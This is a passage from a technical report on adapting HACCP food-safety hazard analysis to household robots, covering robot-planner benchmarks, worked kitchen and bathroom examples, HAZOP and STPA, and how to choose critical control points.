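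Models may also recognise a hazard but fail to act on it. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro written descriptions of kitchen scenes. It identified 92.5 per cent of the hazards when asked about them, but dealt with only 60.1 per cent when carrying out a household task. They tested this model on just 100 examples, though most of the other ten models also showed wide gaps. A team assessing a robot therefore has to observe what its planner does, as well as asking it what might go wrong.

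### When the planner has both the rules and the history

*HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 624 tasks, each starting partway through a household job. The planner receives the hygiene rules, the contact history, and its remaining time and supplies. It must finish the job safely or correctly report that this is impossible, as it is in 20 of the tasks. Chen and colleagues call the share of tasks that a planner handles correctly its safe resolution rate. Software checks each plan by replaying the whole history, so the score doesn't depend on an AI judge.

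In one example, a robot with two grippers uses the left one to touch a contaminated tray and then the handle of a spoon. The robot washes both grippers, but the spoon is still contaminated, so it contaminates the right gripper when that gripper takes hold of it. The robot must then wash or replace the right gripper's contact pad before handling fruit.

| Planner | Safe resolution rate | Invalid plans | No plan, or wrongly reported the task as impossible |
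|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.5% | 108 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46.6% | 194 | 139 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7% | 44 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.7% | 48 | 10 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 163 | 43 |
| Rule-SAT | 30.9% | 4 | 427 |
| Hygiene-NSP | 94.4% | 0 | 35 |

The first five planners are language models working alone. An invalid plan breaks at least one requirement, which may concern time or supplies instead of hygiene, so the table doesn't show how many plans would have spread contamination. At least one would have, a DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plan for storing leftovers. It put everything in the right place, but the gripper picked up peanut residue from a shared handle and then gripped a protected food container.

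A robot could avoid much of this reasoning by washing everything after every contact, but that would waste time and might use up its supplies. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each safe plan with the safe plan that used the least of what the user most wanted to save. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 98 plans that were safe but used more resources than necessary. In 41 of them, the first resource it overused was water or replacement parts.

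To confirm that history changed the right answer, Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that were identical except for their contact records. They then replayed each of the planners' saved plans, unchanged, against the other history in its pair. When the difference in history was relevant to the task, none of the 1,699 plans that had been both safe and most efficient remained both. Some were still safe but now included an unnecessary wash. When the difference was irrelevant, all 1,288 replays gave the same result as before. The test shows that a planner can't choose the best plan from the current scene alone.

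Hygiene-NSP, which Chen and colleagues built, plans in three steps. GPT-5.6-Sol extracts the goals, objects and deadlines from the request. Ordinary software then replays the contact history under the hygiene rules to determine what is currently contaminated. Finally, a constraint solver searches for a schedule of actions that meets every stated condition. Rule-SAT uses the same solver but interprets requests with fixed rules instead of a language model, and it usually produced no plan.

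The most useful comparison is between Hygiene-NSP and GPT-5.6-Sol alone, since both use the same language model. The model produced 108 invalid plans alone and none when software handled the history and the schedule. The safe resolution rate also rose by 16 points, and in food preparation it rose from 76.2 to 100 per cent. Written rules help, but a language model can still misapply them to a long chain of earlier contacts. Hygiene-NSP's solver also handles deadlines and supplies, so better contact tracking accounts for only part of the gain.

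Hygiene-NSP's remaining failures are also less dangerous, because it stops when it can't find a plan instead of serving contaminated food. It produced no invalid plans, but the planner and the checking software apply the same hygiene rules, so neither will detect a rule that is wrong about how bacteria spread. In cleaning and laundry, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher safe resolution rate than Hygiene-NSP, 92.3 per cent against 86.9.

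### A test on a physical robot arm

Chen and colleagues have yet to test their planner on a physical robot, and *SafeManip* (2026) tracks contamination during a robot's movements in simulation. The closest physical test is in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They gave a Franka Panda robot arm four tasks, one of which involved food contamination, and ran each planner ten times per task. Three existing planners based on GPT-4o finished the food task in all ten runs, but never safely. Li and colleagues' own planner, SafeMem, finished it safely every time. Without its memory, SafeMem finished eight runs, none of them safely.

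SafeMem keeps a map of the objects its camera has seen and how they relate to one another. A language model checks each proposed action against the map and triggers a new plan if it finds a risk. How the memory was organised made a large difference. In simulated tasks covering several hazards, SafeMem completed the tasks safely 59 per cent of the time with the map, 21 per cent with no memory, and 13 per cent when the checking model received every past image instead of the map.

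Ten safe runs out of ten are encouraging, but a planner that was safe only 74 per cent of the time would get the same result about once in twenty attempts. In simulation, SafeMem completed only half of the food contamination tasks safely. Its map mainly records where things are, using relations such as "on", "in" and "near", none of which captures what an object has touched. The experiment therefore supports giving robots a memory for hazards that have gone out of view, but it is weak evidence that they can track contamination from one object to the next. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that SafeMem can't anticipate dangers from things it has never observed, so people would have to identify those dangers before the robot starts work.

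## Finding the hazards step by step

The first six steps of the Codex Alimentarius procedure are one way to find a robot's hazards before it starts work. Suppose a robot maker follows them for a home robot that cooks chicken thighs, makes a green salad and stores the leftovers.

### The team, the food and the people who eat it

The maker first assembles a team. Codex Alimentarius strongly recommends a mix of disciplines, such as microbiology, chemistry, engineering and public health, and suggests including people who work in production, maintenance and cleaning. A microbiologist knows that some bacterial spores survive cooking. The engineer who designed the gripper might know that its pads have a seam where chicken juice could collect, and a cleaner would ask what else the dishcloth has wiped. A team has trouble noticing gaps in its own knowledge. At Snow Brand's factory, neither the manager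 nor the staff knew that the toxin survives heating.

The team also sets the plan's scope, meaning the foods and processes it covers and the general hygiene programmes it relies on. Here the scope is one meal and its leftovers.

The second step, describing the food, reveals two facts that a list of robot actions would leave out. The salad isn't cooked, so nothing kills bacteria that reach it. The leftovers are kept for days, so their hazards continue after the task "make dinner" ends.

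Third, the team describes who will eat the food and how. If the household includes someone frail or pregnant, the maker may need tighter controls and more frequent checks, as Codex Alimentarius suggests for vulnerable groups. The team must also consider known misuse. Codex gives the example of a soup mix that its maker expects people to cook, although many are known to stir it uncooked into dips. Similarly, a robot's plan might count on reheating to kill any bacteria that grew in leftover chicken, but someone may eat the chicken cold, a hazard the team would miss if it studied only the robot's actions.

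### Drawing the process and checking it in the home

Next comes the flow diagram, whose inputs include water and the materials that touch the food. It also shows where waste leaves. In words, the diagram for the chicken dinner might be:

1. Take the chicken and lettuce out of the refrigerator.
2. Wash the lettuce in the sink. Tap water comes in.
3. Cut the chicken. The board, the knife and both grippers touch it, and its packaging goes in the bin.
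4. Put the chicken in a hot pan with tongs, cook it, and lift it onto a plate with the same tongs.
5. Clean the board, knife, tongs and grippers. Water, detergent and a cloth come in.
6. Cut the lettuce on the board and put it in a bowl.
7. Serve the chicken and salad.
8. Put the leftover chicken in a container, cool it and refrigerate it.
9. On another day, serve the leftovers cold or reheated, or return to step 6 and add them to a new salad.

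The diagram shows a hazard that the earlier descriptions leave out. In step 4 the robot uses the same tongs on the raw and the cooked chicken, and it doesn't clean them until step 5. The loop from step 9 back to step 6 also matters, because the cooked chicken touches the board again and won't be cooked again afterward.

Drawing the tools as well as the food is important. If the team had drawn only the food, the chicken and the lettuce would be separate lines that first meet on the plate, and nobody could see how bacteria got from one to the other.

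Someone who knows the process well then compares the diagram with what really happens, at all stages and hours of operation. Otherwise, the team could do every other step well for a process that differs from the real one. In a factory, the checker might find that the night shift skips a step. In a home, they might find that the dishwasher is full every evening, so the robot rinses the chicken board in the sink where it washes lettuce. Or the robot might leave for its charger after serving, while the leftovers sit on the table for two hours.

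### Filling in the worksheet

The sixth step is the hazard analysis itself. For each step in the diagram, the team lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards that the step could introduce, control or make worse. It decides whether the plan must address each one, writes down why, and lists possible control measures. Four rows for the chicken dinner might look like this:

| Step | Hazard and source | Address in the plan? | Reason | Possible measures |
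|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Cut the chicken | Physical: metal from a chipped knife | No | Knives rarely chip, and the robot's maintenance programme includes blade checks | Inspect the blade |
| 4. Cook the chicken | Biological: *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* in the raw meat | Yes | Raw chicken often carries them, and no later step is certain to kill them | Heat the meat through |
| 6. Cut the lettuce | Biological: *Campylobacter* from the chicken, carried by the board, knife or grippers | Yes | People eat the lettuce raw | Cut the lettuce first; clean and disinfect in between; use a second board |
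| 8. Cool the leftovers | Biological: *Clostridium perfringens* spores that survived cooking and grow while the meat is warm | Yes | Someone may eat the leftovers cold | Use shallow containers; refrigerate promptly |

The team decides later which of these steps become critical control points. Codex Alimentarius allows some businesses a simpler analysis that treats all biological hazards as one group, but warns that spore-forming bacteria can need different controls. A team that wrote only "cooking kills bacteria" would have missed the hazard in the last row.

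The "no" in the first row is also useful because it shows an auditor that the team considered metal fragments. If a blade chips, the auditor can check whether the stated reason was sound.

The worksheet has a serious gap for sequence-dependent harm, though. Its rows follow the planned order, and no column prompts the team to consider what happens if the robot swaps two steps or leaves one out. The lettuce row is there because someone traced the board back to the chicken and doubted that the cleaning would always happen. A more trusting team could have written "No, the robot has just cleaned the board." That answer might satisfy the Codex rules, under which a team considers its general hygiene programmes when judging how likely a hazard is.

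### A bathroom and two cleaning products

The same robot also cleans the bathroom. It sprays bleach on the toilet and basin, waits, rinses, wipes an acidic descaler over the taps and shower screen, rinses again, and puts the cloth and bottles away.

The important worksheet row is for applying the descaler. The chemical hazard is chlorine gas, which can form when the descaler mixes with bleach left on a surface, in the cloth or in the drain. The plan must address it because people could breathe in the gas in a small room. Possible measures are using only one of the products on each visit, rinsing thoroughly between products, and keeping a separate cloth for each.

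The third and fifth steps of the procedure matter most here. The third, asking about users, might reveal that someone in the home has asthma. The fifth, asking how people really use the room, might reveal that a parent pours bleach into the toilet each morning and leaves it there. The robot's diagram would then begin too late, because the bleach, the first of the two products, was in place before the robot arrived and would not appear in a log of the robot's actions.

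### Asking what happens if a step moves

Since the 1970s, chemical engineers have used hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP, to examine departures from a plan. A team combines a measurable quantity, such as flow, with a guideword, such as "more" or "reverse", and works out what could follow. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, adapted this method to robots. The analyst first draws the robot's tasks in UML, a standard set of diagrams for designing software. Some of these diagrams show, from top to bottom, the messages that pass between a person and the robot. A message may be a button press, a gesture or a push. The analyst then applies each guideword to each message.

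The table shows six guidewords that concern order, timing or a missing step. The counts come from a study of a mobile factory robot with an arm. The kitchen examples apply the same guidewords to the chicken dinner.

| Guideword | Example from the chicken dinner | Cases considered | Cases the analyst found meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot never cleans the board | 91 | 75 |
| Reverse | It cuts the lettuce, then cleans the board | 91 | 43 |
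| Before | It lifts out the cooked chicken before cleaning the tongs | 92 | 32 |
| After | It washes the lettuce after cutting it | 91 | 15 |
| Early | It takes the chicken off the heat too soon | 91 | 28 |
| Late | It refrigerates the leftovers hours late | 91 | 28 |

Asking about missing messages turned up the most meaningful cases in these diagrams. The other five guidewords accounted for about a quarter of the total, so questions about order and timing were worth asking even for a robot that doesn't handle food.

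Guiochet reports three trials, on the factory robot, a similar one and a robotic walking aid for patients. In each, one analyst found between 16 and 28 hazards in less than half a month. For the walking aid, the analyst found every hazard that a conventional workshop of experts had found, plus several more, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The result is encouraging, but the laboratory that developed the method also ran the trials, and the hazards were mostly falls and collisions.

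A kitchen team would also have to apply the guidewords to the steps of the flow diagram instead of to messages, because a cutting board and a lettuce don't exchange any. Applying six guidewords to nine steps gives 54 questions, which a team could work through in a day or two. In the bathroom example, "reverse" would add little because chlorine forms whichever product goes on first, but the team would find the hazard at once by applying "no" to the rinse.

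System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson set out in a 2011 book, covers timing even more directly. Analysts draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider whether harm could follow if it is missing, unwanted, too early, too late, out of order, or stopped too soon or too late. STPA would suit a planner that records the board as clean because no sensor detects chicken juice. Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model scenarios, and that treating users as controllers is an unclear way to describe people interacting with a robot. But Guiochet was defending a rival method, and compared the two on paper without trying both on the same robot.

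### Surveying the surroundings and past injuries

Guidewords can also direct attention to the wrong place. In 2011 a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory spent six sessions analysing a proposed robot waiter, using guidewords for functions that are missing, unwanted, mistimed or wrong. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reports that the discussion kept drifting from the robot's internal faults to its surroundings. The team could not judge how serious a collision would be without knowing whether the robot would hit a chair or a child.

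The team therefore developed the environmental survey, which analysts do before they study the robot's functions. They list whatever the robot might meet in three groups: fixed features such as floors and steps, objects, and agents such as people, animals and other machines. In the first trial, four people found many hazards in less than two hours, including a robot slipping on a spilled drink. However, they ignored one column of the form and needed help from the method's developers to finish.

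The survey's categories cover what is present, but not the order of events. For the chicken dinner, the survey might help the team notice something the flow diagram leaves out, such as a cat walking across the cutting board, but it would not show that the lettuce comes after the chicken.

The waiter study also shows why the on-site check matters. Its designers assumed that staff would clean up spills promptly and that the robot could handle hot and cold drinks in the same way. Those assumptions were reasonable for a robot they didn't plan to build. For a real product, someone would need to visit the bar on a busy night and see how quickly staff clean up spills.

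Google DeepMind's ASIMOV project, from 2025, instead uses hospital injury reports to generate safety rules for robots and descriptions of dangerous situations. The rules therefore reflect real accidents, including some that a design team might never imagine. However, such reports probably suit immediate injuries best, because a patient with a scald can usually name the pan that caused it. Someone with a *Campylobacter* infection may fall ill days after the meal and never connect the illness with a salad, so outbreak investigations are a better source for delayed harms.

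### Where robot benchmarks get their hazards

People who write safety tests for robots also have to find hazards, and their tests can detect only the hazards they list. For *IS-Bench*, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of household scenes with lists of objects and tasks, and asked for at least 15 safety tips per scene. People then removed risks that were extremely rare or hard to simulate, which left 30 principles. Each applies before or after a risky action.

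This format captures some order, but the software checks the state of the simulated home, not how it got that way. Later precautions also have no deadline, because any later action that meets the condition is enough. A robot could leave chicken out all day and still pass by refrigerating it in the evening.

Five of the 30 principles concern food contamination, and none mentions raw meat. Four concern chemicals, and none mentions mixing cleaning products. Under another principle, the robot lets hot liquids cool to room temperature before refrigerating them, so that the container doesn't break. A microbiologist on the team would probably have objected, because a large pot of stew cools so slowly this way that *C. perfringens* multiplies in it.

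*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 causes of hazards, compiled from earlier research, brainstorming and exploration with language models. Each cause combines one action with the properties of the objects involved, such as slicing food with a knife that isn't clean. The simulator records only whether the knife is clean, so it treats breadcrumbs and chicken juice the same. Its list of objects includes eggs but no raw meat, and anything hot returns to room temperature as soon as the robot switches off the heat. The test therefore can't include contamination from raw chicken or the slow cooling of leftovers.

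Two language models also rated the severity of each hazard. They rated placing an electronic device in water "high" and slicing food with a dirty knife "moderate". Three people who compared 30 pairs of hazards agreed with the models' ranking in 93 per cent of cases, so the ratings may well reflect common opinion. A HACCP team would rate severity by the effect on the eater's health, so it would have to consider what had made the knife dirty.

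In the planning test, Gemini 3 Pro completed 36 per cent of the 243 tasks safely without safety guidance. It completed 78 per cent safely, the best result of the nine models, when it received safety guidelines and examples and then reviewed its own plan. Because the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, the improvement is good evidence that a planner can use a list of hazards, but it can't show whether the list is complete.

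Safety documents are a third source. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built VIRF, a system that takes its rules from such documents. Software searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model drafts a formal rule, citing the sentences that support it. A human expert accepts, corrects or rejects the draft. This process produced 92 rules in two days, and their breadth revealed gaps in existing benchmarks, including chemical and food safety hazards. On a set of home safety tasks, a planner that had to follow the rules took no hazardous actions and met 77 per cent of its goals.

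VIRF links each rule to its evidence, which is close to what HACCP requires. But it starts from documents rather than a particular kitchen, so it can miss a hazard that arises only from how one household works. Its published example of a rule, about a metal pot in a running microwave, also concerns a single moment. The software checks all the steps of a plan in parallel to save time, so it could enforce a rule about contact history only if the description of each step included that history.

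### What a HACCP worksheet would add

The flow diagram would be the most useful addition. The lists behind *IS-Bench* and *CAPSafe* attach each hazard to an action, so nobody had to follow a cutting board or tongs through a whole meal to compile them. A team that did so would almost certainly notice that neither benchmark includes raw meat.

The worksheet's column of reasons would also let readers see why a hazard was dropped and dispute the decision. The published list for *IS-Bench* contains only the principles that passed the filter, so a reader can't tell whether its compilers considered raw meat and dropped it as too hard to simulate, or never thought of it.

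These benefits take time and expertise, and most of the rival methods are quicker or better at raising questions about order. A robot maker could combine them, using HACCP as the framework and taking most of the questions about sequence from other methods. Software like VIRF could draft worksheet rows with their evidence, an environmental survey could add the people and animals missing from the diagram, and HAZOP guidewords could prompt the missing questions about order and timing.

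We don't yet know whether such a team would find more hazards. The closest evidence is Guiochet's comparison on the walking aid, but neither side in it used HACCP. In a fair trial, several teams would analyse the same cooking robot, each using a different method. The organisers would list sequence-dependent hazards from real outbreaks, keep the list from the teams, and count how many of the hazards each team found.

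## Hazard analysis when the process keeps changing

The chicken dinner in the last section had nine steps, and a team could analyse them once and reuse the result for as long as the robot repeated them. But the next evening someone asks for fried rice with the leftover chicken. The usual board is in the dishwasher, and halfway through, a teenager borrows the knife to slice raw bacon and puts it back. The robot now needs a sequence of steps that nobody has drawn as a flow diagram, and its plan doesn't include the teenager's use of the knife.

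The most serious objection to using HACCP for household robots is that their process keeps changing. A factory can do one hazard analysis for millions of identical packs. Its team can check the flow diagram by watching the line, and can test a control before relying on it. Codex Alimentarius calls for a review whenever a significant change, such as a new ingredient, product or piece of equipment, could affect the hazards. A cereal plant might have a few such changes a year, whereas a robot that cooks whatever people ask for might have one at every meal. The robot's maker also cannot control what is in the refrigerator or who walks through the kitchen.

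Restaurants have a milder version of the same problem, and American regulators have been working on it since the early 1980s.

### How restaurants group their dishes

FDA's *Managing Food Safety* (2006), a manual for restaurants and food shops, describes an industry where menus, suppliers and staff change often and cooks handle many kinds of food together. FDA considers "textbook" HACCP impractical in most of these businesses and recommends the process approach, in which a restaurant sorts its dishes into a few types of process and analyses each type once. The State of Michigan's *Management of Food Safety Practices* (2006) reproduces an annex on the same method from the Food Code, FDA's model rules for restaurants and shops.

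The types depend on how many times the food passes completely through the temperature danger zone (5 °C to 57 °C), where bacteria can multiply.

| Process | Complete trips through the danger zone | Typical steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooking | None | Receive, store, prepare, hold, serve | Green salad |
| Same-day service | One | Receive, store, prepare, cook, hold, serve | Fried chicken |
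| Complex preparation | Two or more | Receive, store, prepare, cook, cool, reheat, hold hot, serve | Chilli made the day before |

Fried chicken passes through the temperature danger zone once, as it cooks. Chilli made a day ahead passes through it three times, during cooking, cooling and reheating, which gives any spores that survive cooking more chances to grow.

One analysis can cover dozens of dishes because different hazards often need the same control. Baked chicken may carry *Campylobacter* and meatloaf may carry *E. coli* O157, but in both cases the cook heats the meat through and then keeps it hot. Only the cooking temperature differs. FDA considers analyzing each dish separately laborious and generally unnecessary.

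Dishes with the same name can belong to different groups. The FDA puts chicken salad made from canned chicken under "no cooking", but puts it under "complex preparation" when it's made from raw chicken, because the cook has to heat the meat and then cool it. A robot that classified chicken salad by name could therefore apply the wrong controls. It would have to classify the dish by the steps it planned to take.

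The grouping works well for time and temperature but leaves out contact history. A green salad stays in the "no cooking" group even if someone has just cut raw chicken on the same board. The FDA handles cross-contamination through general controls for every dish, such as washing hands and keeping raw meat away from ready-to-eat food. Those controls depend on trained staff and a supervising manager, which homes don't have.

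FDA wrote the manual for voluntary use, but written plans may soon become common in American restaurants. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Releases 2026 Food Code* (2026) explains that most restaurants will need a written food safety management system within four years after their state or city adopts the new edition. Regulators may exempt restaurants that pose little risk.

### Ready-made plans for small businesses

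Small businesses may lack the money and expertise to write a HACCP plan, so Codex Alimentarius lets them start from a generic one by a regulator or trade association if they tailor it to their own foods and processes. They may also record only deviations instead of every measurement. They should still consider all seven HACCP principles, although Codex accepts that good hygiene practices alone are enough for some businesses.

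European regulators have moved in the same direction. The European Food Safety Authority found that HACCP plans can be too difficult for shops with only a few staff, and proposed a simpler method for butchers, grocers, bakeries, fishmongers and ice cream shops. The method does not require shops to rank hazards. The European Commission then issued guidance under which good hygiene practices could be enough in small shops, according to Food Safety News' *EU guidance covers food safety in small firms and for food donations* (2020).

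In Britain, the Food Standards Agency supplies a ready-made pack called Safer Food, Better Business. It contains safe-method sheets for cleaning, chilling, cooking and avoiding cross-contamination, and a diary where the owner notes anything that goes wrong. The owner doesn't have to know what *Clostridium perfringens* is, because experts have already done the hazard analysis for thousands of similar kitchens.

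A robot maker could do the same and ship each robot with a plan that experts had written for typical homes. Somebody would still have to tailor the plan, for example by telling the robot which sink people use for raw meat. Recording only deviations saves a busy cook time, but it makes less sense for a robot, which can log everything with almost no effort. A diary of known problems also wouldn't include a wash that the robot had skipped without noticing.

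### Studies of home kitchens

By 1994, every link in the food chain except the home had been urged to adopt HACCP. That year, Griffith and Worsfold considered its use in homes in *Application of HACCP (hazard analysis critical control point) to food preparation practices*. They suggested using HACCP to learn about hazards in the home and using the results to plan health campaigns and audits. Researchers have mostly followed that suggestion, using HACCP to assess home cooks rather than asking the cooks to run a HACCP plan.

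For the thesis *Food safety behaviour in the home*, Worsfold (1997) watched 108 people prepare foods often involved in food poisoning outbreaks. Worsfold analysed the hazards of the recipes, measured food temperatures and scored each cook on how well they used the appropriate controls. Worsfold found that most people cooked food safely, but more than half cooked it well before the meal, and few did anything to cool it faster. Some kept cooked food at room temperature for long periods or reheated it inadequately, and there were many opportunities for cross-contamination.

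Researchers in Ireland filmed people cooking in their own homes and in test kitchens, and swabbed the kitchens before and after (safefood, *Assessment of the critical control points during domestic food preparation*). In *Identification of critical points during domestic food preparation*, Kennedy, Nolan and colleagues (2011) added laboratory tests of the meat and salad, a temperature check of the cooked meat, and a questionnaire. They identified cooking, preventing cross-contamination, and storage as the three critical points.

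Food Safety Magazine describes a survey from 2000 in which American auditors observed 115 households in 74 metropolitan areas, from preparing the meal to storing the leftovers, and compared what they saw with a restaurant standard, the 1999 Food Code. Each inspection took about an hour of the auditor's time.

Worsfold and the Irish researchers both found that what people did differed from what they reported doing. A robot maker who relied on a questionnaire to check the flow diagram would therefore probably get a diagram of a cleaner kitchen than the real one.

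Contact history is a particular weakness. *Development and Piloting of a Food Safety Audit Tool* cites research in which up to 71 per cent of people touched kitchen surfaces directly after handling raw meat. *Review of Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in Poultry Meat* cites survey results in which two-thirds of households used the same cutting board for raw chicken and ready-to-eat food, and half of those households cleaned it without soap.

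Washing kitchen tools with detergent may not be enough to prevent cross-contamination. In *Experimental cross-contamination of chicken salad with Salmonella enterica serovars Typhimurium and London*, researchers prepared contaminated chicken in Cambodian households and washed everything once with water and detergent. *Salmonella* remained on 12 of 18 cutting boards and 9 of 18 knives. A Vietnamese experiment, *Simulating Cross-Contamination of Cooked Pork with Salmonella enterica from Raw Pork*, found that shared utensils could contaminate cooked pork even after a wash, but no contamination occurred with a separate board and knife. Separate tools also suit a robot whose plans keep changing, because they work in whatever order it handles the food.

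These studies give the transfer some support. Researchers using HACCP found critical mistakes in ordinary homes. Apart from undercooking, these mistakes concerned cooling, storage, reheating and cross-contamination, most of which depend on order or timing. But Worsfold knew the recipes in advance, whereas a robot maker has to control hazards in dishes that nobody has chosen yet. The maker could approve families of processes, write rules about the properties of objects, or have software analyse every new plan.

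### Approving families of processes

The first option copies restaurants. Experts analyse a small number of process families, and the robot's planner matches each request to a family and adds that family's controls. FDA's three groups would each be split by whether the robot will handle raw meat in the same session as food eaten without further cooking, giving six families. Cleaning would need its own families, such as using a single product or using two with a rinse in between.

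The added controls would be valuable because recipes often omit them. *Content Analysis of Food Safety Information in Apple-Drying Recipes* found handwashing instructions in only three blogs and two university advisory sources, and in none of the videos or cookbooks. A robot that built its plans from recipes alone would omit the same controls.

Six analyses are manageable, and an auditor can read them all, but the robot must sometimes refuse a request or ask for help. Similarly, the Food Code requires restaurants to get special permission and the regulator's approval of a full HACCP plan before they use certain high-risk methods. A household robot asked to cure a ham could reasonably decline until its maker had approved a family that covers curing.

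The families are weakest when a plan changes midway. Suppose the robot fries chicken for dinner under the same-day rules, and two hours later someone asks it to save the rest for tomorrow. The dish now belongs under complex preparation, but the controls on cooling should have started when the chicken left the pan. Switching rules helps only if the robot has timed the chicken since then, so it would have to time even food it expected people to eat at once.

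### Writing rules about properties

A rule such as "wash the wooden board after cutting chicken" stops working when the robot cuts the chicken on a plate. *SafeManip*, the manipulation benchmark mentioned earlier, ties its rules to properties of objects instead. A kitchen version might treat anything that touches raw meat as contaminated until the robot has cleaned and disinfected it, and forbid contaminated things from touching food that people will eat without further cooking. This rule would cover plates, tongs, grippers and dishes that no expert had analysed.

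*HygieneRoboBench* gives an idea of how widely such rules can apply. Chen and colleagues drew on published studies and public-health guidance to write one set of rules for how contamination spreads and what removes it. They used these rules for every task in the benchmark, across seven areas of the home and jobs as different as cooking, laundry and pet care.

With shared rules, the robot also handles interruptions better, because it can replay its contact history with the new event added and replan from there. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 tasks in which a new contact affected the rest of the job and 50 in which it didn't. Hygiene-NSP, their own planner, handled 90 per cent of the first group correctly and 92 per cent of the second. In five of its nine failures it reached no answer, and in the other four it wrongly reported the task as impossible. Gemini 3.6 Flash had seven failures,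 but three were invalid plans.

In those tests, however, every planner received a record of the contact. A real robot would have to notice the teenager slicing bacon, and might miss it while facing the stove. It could treat everything it hadn't watched as contaminated, but would then do much more washing.

A robot may also notice a breach of the hygiene rules too late to correct it. Twenty-four of the benchmark's tasks begin after such a breach, and 14 of those can no longer be finished safely. That proportion depends on how Chen and colleagues built the tasks, so it is weak evidence about real homes, but a robot does need permission to stop and throw food away.

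The main difficulties are writing the rules and recognising the properties. If the robot mistakes a used chicken marinade for a sauce, it will apply the right rules to the wrong substance. The property "clean" can also mislead, as the washed boards in Cambodia show. The rules can cover only the kinds of hazard that their writers thought of.

### Analysing every new plan

A language model could also carry out a fresh hazard analysis before each job. It would draw the flow diagram, apply the HAZOP guidewords, fill in the worksheet and consider who would be eating that evening. This is the only option that might catch a hazard nobody had written a rule for, such as plastic trays stored in the oven.

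A language model could answer the guideword questions for a whole dinner in minutes but would have to start again for each request. The quality of the answers is a bigger concern. In *IS-Bench*, asking GPT-4o to identify the risks first worked no better than a general reminder. Current models would probably do better, but their analysis would still lack steps that HACCP requires. No one would have compared the flow diagram with the kitchen, and there might be no evidence that a control invented that evening worked.

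A change partway through cooking makes the analysis out of date, so the robot has to pause and repeat it while the food gets warmer. Analysing only the step that changed would be quicker but could miss the danger. When the teenager slices bacon, the fried rice is not yet affected. The hazard appears several steps later, when the robot uses the same knife to cut raw spring onions for the topping.

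Restaurants already combine process families with general rules about contact, and a robot maker could do the same. For the fried rice, the complex-preparation family would cover cooling and reheating the chicken, and a property rule would mark the knife as contaminated. A new analysis could then look for anything unusual about the evening. Its conclusions would be the least tested, so the maker could let it add precautions or stop the job, but never remove a control that experts had approved.

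## Choosing the control points and setting the limits

The hazard analysis of the chicken dinner left three hazards that the plan must address: bacteria in the raw chicken, bacteria carried to the lettuce, and bacteria growing in the leftovers. The team now has to decide which steps become CCPs and set a critical limit for each.

### Four questions for each step

Codex Alimentarius offers a decision tree for choosing CCPs. For each significant hazard at each step, the team answers up to four questions in order:

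1. Can the prerequisite programme, such as routine cleaning, control the hazard well enough at this step? If so, the step is not a CCP.
2. Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the step is not a CCP, and the team looks at later steps.
3. Will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the CCP.
4. Can this step do so? If it can, it is a CCP. If it can't, the team changes the step, the process or the product and analyses the hazards again.

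| Step and hazard | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chicken: bacteria already in the meat | No | No | | | Not a CCP |
| Cook the chicken: the same bacteria | No | Yes, heat | No | Yes | CCP |
| Cut the lettuce: bacteria from the board, if the team trusts routine cleaning | Yes | | | | Not a CCP |
| Cut the lettuce: bacteria from the board, if it doesn't | No | Yes, a separate board | No | Yes | CCP |
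| Cool the leftovers: *C. perfringens* | No | Yes, fast cooling | No, someone may eat them cold | Yes | CCP |

Cooking and cooling are easy to classify. Codex gives them as an example of one organism needing two CCPs, because its spores survive cooking.

Whether the lettuce step is a control point depends entirely on question 1. Most restaurants would answer yes and leave the board to general hygiene. A robot maker has reasons to answer no, because washing with detergent often failed to remove *Salmonella* from boards in the Cambodian experiment, and no kitchen manager supervises the robot's washing.

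Practitioners dispute this question too. A reader's comment on HACCP Mentor's *Revised CCP Decision Tree adopted by Codex* calls it nonsense, arguing that prerequisite programmes by definition can't control a significant hazard. The Codex definition doesn't go that far, but some of the countries and organisations consulted on the draft made a similar objection. According to the Codex Committee on Food Hygiene's *Proposed Draft Decision Tree* (2021), the drafters kept the question because the revised code allows good hygiene to control any hazard, significant or not. For a robot, one optimistic "yes" could end the analysis, so the team should require the same evidence for that answer as for a critical limit.

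The drafters did drop another question from an earlier version of the tree, about whether contamination could occur or increase at the step. The question gave the wrong result for pasteurising milk. The bacteria are already in the milk and don't increase during heating, so a team could truthfully answer no and conclude that pasteurisation was not a CCP.

### When a later step makes an earlier one safe

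Suppose the robot cuts the chicken, then cuts celery on the unwashed board. If the celery is going into a soup that the robot will boil, the answer to question 3 is yes, because boiling will kill the *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella*. Boiling is therefore the CCP, and cutting the celery isn't. If the celery is going into a salad, no later step will kill the bacteria, so the state of the board matters a great deal.

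Even when the celery is going into soup, the robot still has to keep track of the board's contamination, because the celery leaves chicken juice on the gripper, which may pick up bread next. Boiling also wouldn't destroy a heat-resistant toxin, so question 3 has to be answered separately for each hazard.

Ten minutes later, someone asks for the celery raw. The robot's earlier actions haven't changed, but the answer to question 3 is now no. Washing the board now would protect the next food but not the celery. The robot has to cook the celery, or throw it away and cut some more on a clean board.

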